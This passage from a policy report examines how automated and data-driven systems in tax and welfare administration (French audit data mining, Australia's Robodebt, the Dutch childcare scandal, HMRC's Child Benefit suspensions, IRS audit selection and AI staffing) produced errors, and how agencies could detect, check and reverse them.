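- other audits: 86.2 ÷ 56 = 1.54
- ratio: 0.31 ÷ 1.54 = 0.20

Audits that began with data mining brought in, on average, about a fifth as much as other audits. The Court's averages, €3,473 and €16,676 respectively, give almost the same ratio. Feld presents the gap as evidence that auditors should keep choosing many cases themselves.

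The comparison is biased against data mining, though. The unit that audits France's largest companies doesn't receive the lists, and its large cases raise the average for locally chosen audits. Without that unit, the average falls to €13,056 and the ratio rises to about a quarter. The DGFiP also credits data mining only with cases that no official had already opened, so if an experienced auditor and the software both spot a large fraud, it may count as the auditor's. This is a sensible way to measure what the software adds, but it excludes some of the best cases from the software's total.

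Most important, data mining mainly leads to desk checks, in which an official examines one point, such as a tax credit, without visiting anyone. Suppose that a desk check brings in €2,000 and an on-site audit €40,000, whether software or an auditor chose the case. If 4% of the data-mined audits and 39% of the others were on-site, the data-mined audits would average €3,520 and the others €16,820. The data-mined average is about a fifth of the other, even though the software in this example is exactly as good as the auditors at choosing cases of each kind.

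Quality could differ greatly in either direction without the real figures showing it. To find out, the DGFiP would have to make separate comparisons for desk checks and on-site audits.

It would also have to record how long they take, which it doesn't do. Suppose that an office has 10,000 hours and that a locally chosen audit takes 20 of them. If staff chose every case themselves, they would complete 500 audits and bring in €6.5 million at the Court's average of €13,056. If half their audits came from the lists instead, the result would depend on the time each of those took:

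| Hours per data-mined audit | Audits of each kind | Total tax and penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 455 | €7.5 million |
| 4 | 417 | €6.9 million |
| 5.3 | 395 | €6.5 million |
| 10 | 333 | €5.5 million |

If these cases take less than about five hours each, the 50% target would raise revenue despite the much smaller average. The Court thinks they are probably quick, but says that nobody can confirm this without data on hours. The lack of data is surprising, given how much of its work the administration has reorganised around the lists.

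The DGFiP has measured how often the lists are right for individuals' taxes. Officials made an adjustment in 65% of the income tax cases they audited from the lists. The rate was 93% for one tax break on rented housing. The lists did worse for inheritance tax, because the software often lacked information that notaries held, such as a marriage contract that explained why nobody had filed a return. But the Court points out that these rates don't show what share of all errors the software finds. France has tried random audits for this purpose only on a small scale, with 539 firms in 2022. The DGFiP also had not evaluated the lists for each business tax, even though it uses them most for businesses.

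### The 2025 results

The *Bilan du contrôle fiscal*, the Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics' summary of audit results for 2025, gives a more favourable account. It reports that data mining brought in more than €2.8 billion, up from €2.5 billion in 2024. That was about 16% of the €17.1 billion in tax and penalties from all audits, a larger share than in 2023.

Its share of audits has grown faster. The summary gives two sets of figures for 2025. In one, AI guided over 57% of audits of businesses and over 63% of audits of individuals. In the other, which counts closed cases in certain offices, the shares were 52% and 54.6%. A data-mined audit brought in roughly a sixth as much as another audit on the lower figures and about an eighth as much on the higher ones, compared with a fifth in 2023. The DGFiP has deliberately used the software for more small cases, so the decline doesn't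 mean the software is getting worse. Five remote centres that use AI to check simple cases closed 29,704 cases in 2025 and brought in €84.5 million, or about €2,800 per case. About 77% of those cases led to more tax, which seems a respectable result for work that needs no travel.

The ministry also says that AI raised the median amount from an on-site audit by 11%, from €34,220 to €37,956. This claim is weaker because the DGFiP has been concentrating on cases with more money at stake, which would raise the median even without AI, and because no control group of offices worked without the lists.

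Feld's wider criticism is that audit results fell from €21.2 billion in 2015 to €20.1 billion in 2024 while tax revenue rose by 44%. The DGFiP replies that the 2015 figure included unusual sums from people who came forward about undeclared foreign accounts, and that results rose by 8.1% without those sums. It also argues that deterrence and better help for taxpayers should leave auditors with less to find. Feld answers that prices rose by 19.7% over the same period, and that deterrence can't have improved much when the number of in-depth audits has fallen so sharply.

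Neither side here adjusts for the number of audit staff, and doing so makes the result less clear. After inflation, results per member of staff fell by about 2% if the foreign accounts are included, but rose by about 11% if they are left out. Leaving them out seems fairer to the auditors, since those taxpayers came forward themselves. But even an 11% rise wouldn't show that data mining worked, because the DGFiP was also receiving more information from other countries and choosing larger cases.

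Feld has better evidence about savings. When the DGFiP proposed CFVR, it assumed that each post saved would be worth €79,400 a year, but the actual figure in 2022 was €36,000. Four of the economic and finance ministries' AI systems together saved €20.4 million that year, against a target of €36 million. She recommends that the DGFiP measure such gains before it reorganises any service because of them. Her other proposal, to cap data mining at 50% of audits, has no better support than the original target did. The right share depends on how long the cases take, and might be much higher at two hours each or lower at ten.

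The quarterly lists would make this fairly easy to settle. For a year, the DGFiP could randomly choose which local offices received each new list at once and which received it two quarters later. Auditors in both groups would record their hours and whether each case was a desk check or an on-site audit. The DGFiP could then compare the total each group brought in per hour of work. It wouldn't have to decide whether the software or an auditor deserved credit for a case, because the total would include the money from that case either way.

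## Catching errors that fall on many people at once

A system can do well in a trial and still harm thousands of people through the same mistake, because trials mostly measure averages. A fault that affects only people with irregular pay, or only people who live near a border, may hardly change the average.

Officials who decide cases separately make different mistakes, such as forgetting an exemption or misreading a payslip, and a colleague who looks at the case afresh will often notice. A faulty automated rule produces the same error whenever the same facts come up, so running it again gives the same wrong answer.

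Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases and each decision has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the number of wrong decisions will almost certainly be between 1,850 and 2,150. Now suppose one rule decides every case, and there is a 2% chance that the rule is wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 2,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

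Most faulty rules fall between these extremes, because they are wrong only for certain people. Officials can also share a mistake, for example when they all follow the same bad instruction. The one advantage of a shared mistake is that an agency can correct it for everyone at once, if it can find the people affected.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) called it "a fiasco in public administration" when approving compensation for its victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

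Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The department knew what people had reported for each fortnight, while the tax office held their income for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the department compared the two by dividing the yearly income by 26 and treating the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

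Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings. The software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of earnings in each of the 13 when she had no work. Say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (these figures are invented). The software will calculate that she was due only A$175 a fortnight and was overpaid by A$425, or A$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing.

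Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department asked people to explain the difference between the two figures. If someone didn't, it decided she owed the money. It looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips more than five years old to defend herself.

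According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach also refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

The arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to check, and some officials had checked it. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth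 Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found that four other people, including a former minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023. The government paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021 and will pay up to A$548.5 million more under the settlement that Beach approved. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

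### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimates. For more than a decade it wrongly reclaimed money from tens of thousands of parents, often a year's allowance or more, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An algorithm was only one cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model therefore led staff to examine more foreign parents than their conduct justified. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports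 that staff who received a high-scoring case got no explanation of the score.

Under the tax administration's reading of the law, parents who were examined and couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole allowance. For example, a parent with an allowance of €10,000 who had receipts for only €1,300 of her €1,500 share would owe the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. While it applied, these families would have faced financial ruin even if a model had identified missing receipts with perfect accuracy.

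Officials added to the harm when special teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped their customers' allowances before looking at each family's case. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised one such investigation, which had left more than 200 families without money they depended on. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

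Many families came under suspicion because of the agency they used, so it's hard to say how many would have escaped if the model had never existed. Removing nationality from the model would have reduced discrimination in how cases were chosen, but parents would still have lost everything over a missing receipt.

### Britain's suspended child benefit

Besides collecting tax, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, parents who move abroad lose it, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. In *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes how HMRC tried to find them. HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants to airline records and return the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Between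 August and October 2025, HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 of these people, suspending their payments at the start of each enquiry.

The airline data recorded planned journeys, including some that people never made. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed not to have returned. In Northern Ireland, people who flew out and came back through Dublin crossed a land border that no passenger list covers.

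Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave Parliament the latest results in a September letter. By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed that 14,400 of the families, or 61%, were eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826, or 90%, were eligible.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, rather than an automated system, had decided to suspend the payments. This made little difference to the families, because the staff all relied on the same incomplete records and so their mistakes had a common cause.

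The travel records still helped HMRC find about 9,300 families who were not eligible, and HMRC estimates that it protected £60 million. The Home Office had told HMRC in advance that travel data couldn't establish where someone lived and should only be a starting point for enquiries. HMRC's mistake was to stop payments before making those enquiries.

### Unequal treatment that no single case reveals

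A person who is billed for a debt they do not owe knows that something is wrong, but an error is harder to notice when every decision looks reasonable and only the overall pattern is unfair.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, by Hadi Elzayn and co-authors, found such a pattern at the IRS. The agency doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Suppose 40% of people with a taxpayer's surname are Black, so the odds that she is Black are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If her first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds double. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood, the odds triple to 4 to 1, an 80% probability. This assumes that first names and neighbourhoods are independent of each other and of surnames within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

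The researchers counted a taxpayer with an estimated 80 percent chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one when they compared audit rates. This method tends to understate the gap, while a regression-based alternative tends to overstate it, so the true figure probably lies between the two. The researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

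Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing these audits. If the IRS looked for the most under-reported tax, it would not audit Black claimants at a higher rate than others. If it tried to minimise audits that ended with no change to the tax owed, or looked only for wrongly claimed credits, the rate for Black claimants went up. An agency that promises fewer fruitless audits could therefore widen the gap without intending to.

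The IRS said in May 2023 that its early findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers more often. That September it said it would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and change how it selected them. The change in selection matters as well as the reduction, because halving the audits in every group would leave the ratio between groups the same.

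The best-known example in health care is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors of commercial software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Correcting this difference would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

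The software predicted cost well, so a test against actual costs would have missed the problem. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict a measure that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84%. A triage tool could go wrong in a similar way if its developers used hospital admission to measure who had been seriously ill. People who live far from a hospital, or who avoid hospitals, would seem healthier than they were.

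In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and co-authors tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, changing only details of who the patient was. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for some groups, including Black and homeless patients, and advanced scans more often for people with high incomes. The study used written cases and older models, but a health service could run the same test on its own tool in a few days by changing one detail in several hundred real requests and comparing the triage recommendations.

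It should also check how its nurses treat different groups. Dana Sax and co-authors reported in 2023 that nurses using a standard five-level scale had misjudged the urgency of about a third of 5.3 million emergency visits in California, usually by rating it too high. The nurses underrated urgency more often for Black patients than for white patients. A tool with some bias might still be fairer than the nurse triage it replaced.

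### Checking before the money stops

In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before opening an enquiry into a family. If someone was still working for an employer in Britain, staff usually did not open one. This removed 527 of the 4,183 matches they investigated, or 13%.

HMRC dropped the check before the larger exercise because experienced staff weren't available in time and managers thought the work was too difficult for their temporary replacements. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in the autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments. Doing the check first could therefore have spared more than a third of the eligible families from losing payments. It would have missed others, such as the self-employed, whom payroll records don't cover.

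HMRC now also gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. This costs little compared with the £60 million HMRC says it protected. A family with two children receives about £45 a week, or £195 a month, so if all 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them for an extra month would have cost about £1.8 million. HMRC might also have recovered some of that.

A check works only if it uses information that the rule didn't have. Someone checking a Robodebt debt would have found the mistake by looking at a few payslips, but not by repeating the calculation. In the Dutch case, reading each family's file before stopping its allowance would have protected honest customers of a suspect childcare agency, though not parents with a missing receipt. The IRS would have had to compare groups to find the racial gap in American audits. Checking returns one by one wouldn't have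 revealed it, because many of them probably did contain errors.

### Reasons that a person can contest

An agency gives a useful reason when it states which fact it relied on and what it concluded from that fact. Someone told "We have found a difference in your income" has little to respond to. Many people would see the error at once if they were told, "We have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in the fortnight ending 14 October, because your income for the year was A$26,000."

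In Robodebt notices, the department referred to a difference between the tax office's figures and its own, and asked people to confirm or update their income. Someone could truthfully confirm her income for the year without realising that the department would spread it over fortnights when she had no work.

HMRC's letters made it hard for people to prove they still lived in Britain. When the data showed someone travelling to Europe, the letter for most countries was 14 pages long and had 73 questions. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. A family that had cancelled its trip had no return ticket to send. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they still lived in Britain, and it has since stopped asking for the school and doctor's letters.

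Some of the people who found it easier to clear themselves by phone may have been lying. HMRC thinks the calls help explain why it found a smaller share of people ineligible than in the pilot. That is possible, but the National Audit Office's figures show that the payroll check, which didn't require people to persuade anyone, also removed 22% of cases, up from 13% in the pilot.

Giving clear reasons for a decision doesn't help people who never open the letter or who believe the agency must be right. Officials also can't give clear reasons for decisions they can't explain themselves, as with the Dutch staff who received scores without explanations.

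### Why appeals miss shared errors

People could appeal against a Robodebt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018), a party press release based on figures given to the Senate, reports that 450 people appealed between July 2016 and March 2018. The tribunal had decided 416 cases, setting aside 141 of the debts, or 34%, and changing another ten.

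SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* quotes a department spokeswoman who said that the debts set aside made up less than 0.1% of the reviews that had ended in a debt. If that is right, the 141 debts set aside imply more than 141,000 such reviews, and the 450 people who appealed accounted for at most about 0.3% of them. The department was in effect counting every unchallenged debt as correct.

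A third of the appeals succeeded, which should have worried the department far more. The people who appealed were probably more confident or had better records than most, so the error rate for everyone may not have been a third. But the department could have estimated the error rate among unchallenged debts by picking 300 of them at random and asking employers what they had paid each fortnight. If even 5% were wrong, it could have expected to find about 15 errors.

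HMRC used a similar argument. Before the exercise, it estimated that eligible claimants caught up in it would be less than 1% of everyone on Child Benefit. This was correct, since the 14,400 eligible claimants affected were about 0.2% of the 6.9 million people on the benefit, but they were also 61% of the people whose cases HMRC closed. HMRC later pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Most of the other families were presumably too busy getting their money back to complain or seek compensation.

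HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply, so its count of ineligible families may include some eligible ones who moved house or found the form too daunting. The count rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, then fell to 9,300 by July as HMRC reconsidered some cases. Some families with a good case probably never asked for another look.

Even a successful appeal may correct only one case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* notes that the tribunal's decisions are legally binding. But the department applied them only to the people who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made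 the cases public, so later victims couldn't learn that others had won for the same reason.

An agency should record why each decision was reversed. If someone wins because of an unusual fact about her life, correcting her case may be enough. If she wins because the agency used a yearly average, it should find and reopen every other case in which it did the same, whether or not the people affected have complained.

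### Halting a batch

To stop a shared error early, somebody has to watch for warning signs and have the power to stop the work. HMRC counted calls from the families it was investigating, and the National Audit Office publishes the weekly figures.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8% |
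| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

The share of calls tripled in two weeks while HMRC was opening more cases every week. Complaints about Child Benefit checks didn't rise over the same period, so managers who watched only complaints would have seen nothing wrong. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

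If HMRC had stopped the exercise at the end of the week beginning 29 September, about 14,000 families would not have had their payments suspended that autumn. At the final rate of 61%, about 8,700 of them were eligible. The case for stopping was harder to see at the time, because HMRC had expected more calls as the exercise grew, and the share had already reached 10% for one week in August, when there were fewer than 900 active cases.

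Early results can also be misleading. At the end of November, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the latest figures. The early figure was lower because eligible people replied quickly and HMRC waited longer before closing the other cases. A manager who relied on it would have thought the exercise almost worthless.

A better method is to choose 200 of the first cases at random and pursue every one to an answer before expanding. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found someone ineligible, which would be 122 out of 200. At the later rate of 39%, it would be 78. The difference is far too large to be chance, and HMRC would have known that something had changed since the pilot. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it did something similar. It opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, had a separate team check how staff handled every case, and phoned people to check whether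 they understood the letters.

Stopping new cases doesn't help the people already affected, so the agency must also be able to reverse the whole batch of earlier decisions. To do this, it needs to record which version of the rule and which data it used in each case. It can then restore thousands of payments at once and investigate the doubtful ones afterwards. HMRC partly did this with its 5,327 automatic reinstatements, but those families had already gone without the money for up to about three months.

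The Australian department paused Robodebt's online system in January 2017 after heavy criticism and improved how people interacted with it. An official misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the system was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The department kept averaging incomes for another two and a half years. A pause should end only after someone outside the responsible team has recalculated a sample of cases from original records, such as payslips.

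A triage service has far less time than a tax agency to correct an error. Suppose it updates its question tree on Monday morning, and on Tuesday a nurse notices that callers with chest pain and nausea are getting advice for indigestion. Restoring the old version protects later callers, but the service also has to list everyone who has gone through the faulty branch since Monday and ring them back that day, starting with the oldest and those with a history of heart disease. If it can't produce the list, it will have to wait for them to ring again or arrive at a hospital by ambulance.

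## Keeping staff able to do the work and models supplied with data

Calling back everyone triaged with a faulty question tree requires staff who can judge urgency without it. Keeping a model accurate also requires staff, because someone has to examine cases and record the facts before developers can train the model on them. An agency that cuts staff because its software works well may therefore lose both its fallback and its supply of training data. The IRS is a useful case because GAO was auditing its use of AI in a year when the agency lost about a quarter of its workforce.

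### More projects and fewer people at the IRS

The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022, and GAO counted 126 in June 2025. Staff started 84 of the 126 projects after June 2022, so the other 42 were already under way when the IRS reported 10, and the real increase was probably closer to threefold than twelvefold. That is still fast, and much of the building and testing lay ahead because 77 of the projects weren't yet in operation.

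In the first half of 2025, the IRS lost many of the people who would have done that work.

| Team | What it does | What it lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics | Builds and supports models across the agency | 63 people who worked on AI, about 10% of its staff |
| AI governance | Oversees projects and maintains the inventory | More than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors |
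| Chief Technology Officer's AI team | Tries out new tools | About half its staff |
| Procurement | Buys tools and manages contracts | More than 40% of its staff |

The research unit lost 10% of its staff, and most of the 63 people who left had been designing, developing or overseeing AI projects. Managers also moved some of the remaining specialists to other work to fill gaps. The technology officer's team paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects, and the IRS had disbanded the team by February 2026.

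About 80% of the 126 projects involved some contracting. The IRS bought 25 as finished products, had contractors build 66, and built ten using both contractors and its own staff. Contractors can replace some programmers, but the agency still needs people who know what it has bought. When Treasury asked the IRS to justify individual contracts, officials struggled to answer some questions because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had left.

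Replacing these people will be slow. The IRS was under a hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed one new employee for every four who left. The IRS's short-term hiring plans covered customer support and audit staff. It hadn't worked out which AI skills it needed, and a workforce planning official said Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the missing skills and plan how to replace them. GAO listed all eight as open in spring 2026 and expected an update in the autumn.

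Several tools read the IRS's old code and draft a modern replacement, including for a system written in a 60-year-old language, so the agency expects to need fewer staff who know such languages. But those staff can tell whether the new code calculates the same tax as the old code, so the agency should keep them until they have checked it.

### Can AI make up for the cuts?

In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the IRS planned to make up for at least part of its staff losses through an "AI boom", according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. A year later, IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that technology was helping the agency target audits more efficiently, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026).

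According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*, the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before. Over the same year, the number of audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 to 19,612, and by January 2026 it was 17,517. Better targeting can make up for some of the lost audits, but to bring in as much as before, the remaining audits would have to yield 43% more on average (1/0.7).

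Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. This doesn't show that the models failed, because audits can take years to close and much of a year's revenue comes from cases opened earlier. The division that handles small businesses also stopped opening audits from March to September 2025 because managers didn't know what resources they would have, and that pause would reduce revenue however well the models selected cases.

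New partnership audits fell 76% in two years, from 6,709 in fiscal year 2023 to 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Most of the fall came in 2024, when the IRS was still hiring. TIGTA blames a reorganisation, staff moves and training delays as well as the later cuts.

The IRS's automated collection system, which sends notices and handles unpaid bills, collected $14.1 billion in 2025 with 2,857 employees, compared with $12.7 billion with 4,828 a year earlier. That is an 88% rise per employee, but TIGTA warns against treating it as a gain in productivity. The IRS counted staff at the end of the year, after many had left, and it had recently restarted notices that it had suspended during the pandemic. TIGTA (2025) planned to review how the IRS uses technology in audits and collection, which should provide better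 evidence on whether software can replace staff.

### How losing auditors can weaken a model

IRS officials described to GAO how staff cuts could eventually damage the models themselves:

1. With fewer enforcement staff, the IRS carries out fewer audits.
2. With fewer audits, it knows the correct tax for fewer returns.
3. Developers then have less data to train new models, or to retrain old ones after a change in tax law alters how people behave.
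4. Weaker models choose worse returns, so auditors find less unpaid tax and spend more time on people who owe nothing extra.

A fifth step would make this a loop. If each auditor brings in less, the IRS will find it harder to persuade Congress to pay for more auditors.

GAO reported this loop as a warning from officials and didn't measure it. The loop is most dangerous for models that learn from ordinary audits. The IRS trains DIF, its long-standing formula for scoring returns, on research audits instead, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). DIF could therefore keep working after a sharp fall in ordinary audits, as long as the research audits continued. The newer models that look for unusual amounts don't learn from audit results, though the IRS still needs audits to find out whether they work.

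If the mix of audits stays the same, having less data mainly increases sampling error, the part of an estimate's error that comes from chance. Sampling error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 30% fewer audits, it is multiplied by 1/√0.7, a rise of about 20%, so a margin of plus or minus 5 percentage points becomes 6. For partnerships, with 76% fewer audits, it roughly doubles. Developers can tolerate a 20% rise, but having no data at all on certain kinds of taxpayer would be a more serious problem.

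### The returns nobody audits

A tax agency learns how accurate a return is only if it audits it, and it chooses most returns for audit because they look suspicious. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is a known outcome that a model learns from, such as the extra tax an audit found. The Tax Policy Center's *What is the audit rate?* reports that the IRS audited 0.9% of individual returns for 2011 and 0.3% for 2018. For the other 99.7% of 2018 returns, the agency has the taxpayer's figures and whatever banks and employers reported, but no audit finding.

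Suppose old audits showed that restaurants underpaid by $2,000 on average and online sellers by $1,000. A model trained on those audits assigns all 10,000 of this year's audits to restaurants, which brings in $20 million. But online sellers have since found a new way to hide sales and now underpay by $3,000 on average, so the agency could collect $30 million by auditing them instead. Because the new audits include no online sellers, the model will send auditors to restaurants again after developers retrain it, and would do so even if the agency had audited twice as many restaurants.

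Now suppose the agency sets aside 200 audits a year for randomly chosen online sellers. If the old figures are still right, this costs it $1,000 per audit, or $200,000 a year, which is 1% of its audit revenue. If the sellers have changed, the audits will probably reveal it and let the agency avoid a mistake that would cost $10 million a year. With a standard deviation of $6,000, the estimate for online sellers would be $3,000 plus or minus about $830, clearly above the $2,000 for restaurants.

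Triage has a milder version of this problem. A health service usually gets a diagnosis for the people it sends to hospital, but not for those it tells to stay at home. If developers train only on hospital patients, the model will have little data on people with unusual symptoms whom the old system told to stay at home. Linked hospital and death records would fill most of this gap.

### What random audits cost

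The IRS collects data from randomly chosen returns through the National Research Program. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the agency, describe a sample of about 15,000 returns a year. That number had been falling, and the IRS was under pressure to reduce it further. The agency groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. Examiners check almost every line of these returns, whereas an ordinary audit looks at a few issues.

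These audits are understandably unpopular because they take a long time, bring in less money than targeted ones and put honest people through a detailed examination. Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could get most of the benefit with fewer of these drawbacks by choosing returns partly for their expected yield and partly at random.

The researchers used research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct tax was already known, and simulated an agency that could audit 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Each method had to collect as much tax as possible and estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

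Their method first uses a model to predict the underpayment on each return. The software then groups returns with similar predictions, gives groups with higher predicted risk a higher chance of selection, and draws returns at random within each group. Because all returns, even low-risk ones, have a known chance of selection, analysts can weight the results to represent all returns.

For example, a tax agency might receive 10,000 returns, of which 500 are high-risk and 9,500 low-risk. It audits 150 high-risk returns and finds an average of $5,000 in unpaid tax, and audits 50 low-risk returns and finds an average of $200. The plain average of the 200 audits is $3,800, which is far too high for taxpayers in general. Weighting each group by its number of returns gives (500 × $5,000 + 9,500 × $200) ÷ 10,000, or $440.

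This method's weakness is that each low-risk audit stands for 190 returns. If one of those 50 taxpayers had underpaid by $19,000 more, the estimate would rise from $440 to about $800.

The table shows how the main methods performed. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and spread is how much they varied between runs (one standard deviation). Typical error is the square root of bias² + spread².

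| How the simulated agency chose returns | Tax found | Audits that found almost nothing | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| The researchers' method | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |

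Adding some randomness reduced the tax found by very little. The differences in tax found between the first three methods were small enough to be due to chance. Making even 10% of the audits random cut the bias by more than half.

The researchers prefer their own method because its estimates are right on average regardless of the model's errors, and they consider estimates without that guarantee unacceptable for many public uses. The guarantee is valuable for figures that an agency will average over many years, since averaging tends to cancel chance errors but not bias. But in a single run, their method's estimate was typically three times as far from the truth as the simple mixture's. An agency that wants to know whether evasion rose this year might reasonably choose the mixture, as long as it keeps the random audits separate so that analysts can check the model against them.

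The simulation also gives a rough estimate of what random audits cost. Every method selected audits at random for the first two years, before results were available, so the gap between targeted and random audits built up over the last seven. That gap is about $7,400 per audit, or $110 million a year for 15,000 audits. The estimate is crude because it ignores the extra hours that line-by-line audits take and assumes that the IRS would have equally good targets for all the auditors it freed. Even so, $110 million is less than 2% of the $6.5 billion that audits brought in during 2025, a poor year for the IRS.

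Even in a random audit, an examiner may miss a foreign account, and Henderson and colleagues warn that research audits may give a poor picture of taxpayers with the highest incomes. For these taxpayers, an agency also needs information from banks and other countries, and specialists who know how to use it.

### Does skill fade when software helps?

A nurse who stops judging urgency may forget how. The best-known evidence for such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

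In 2025, Budzyń and co-authors published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a comparison of only those colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it for routine use. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the whole difference was due to lost skill, the doctors were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 when they worked unaided.

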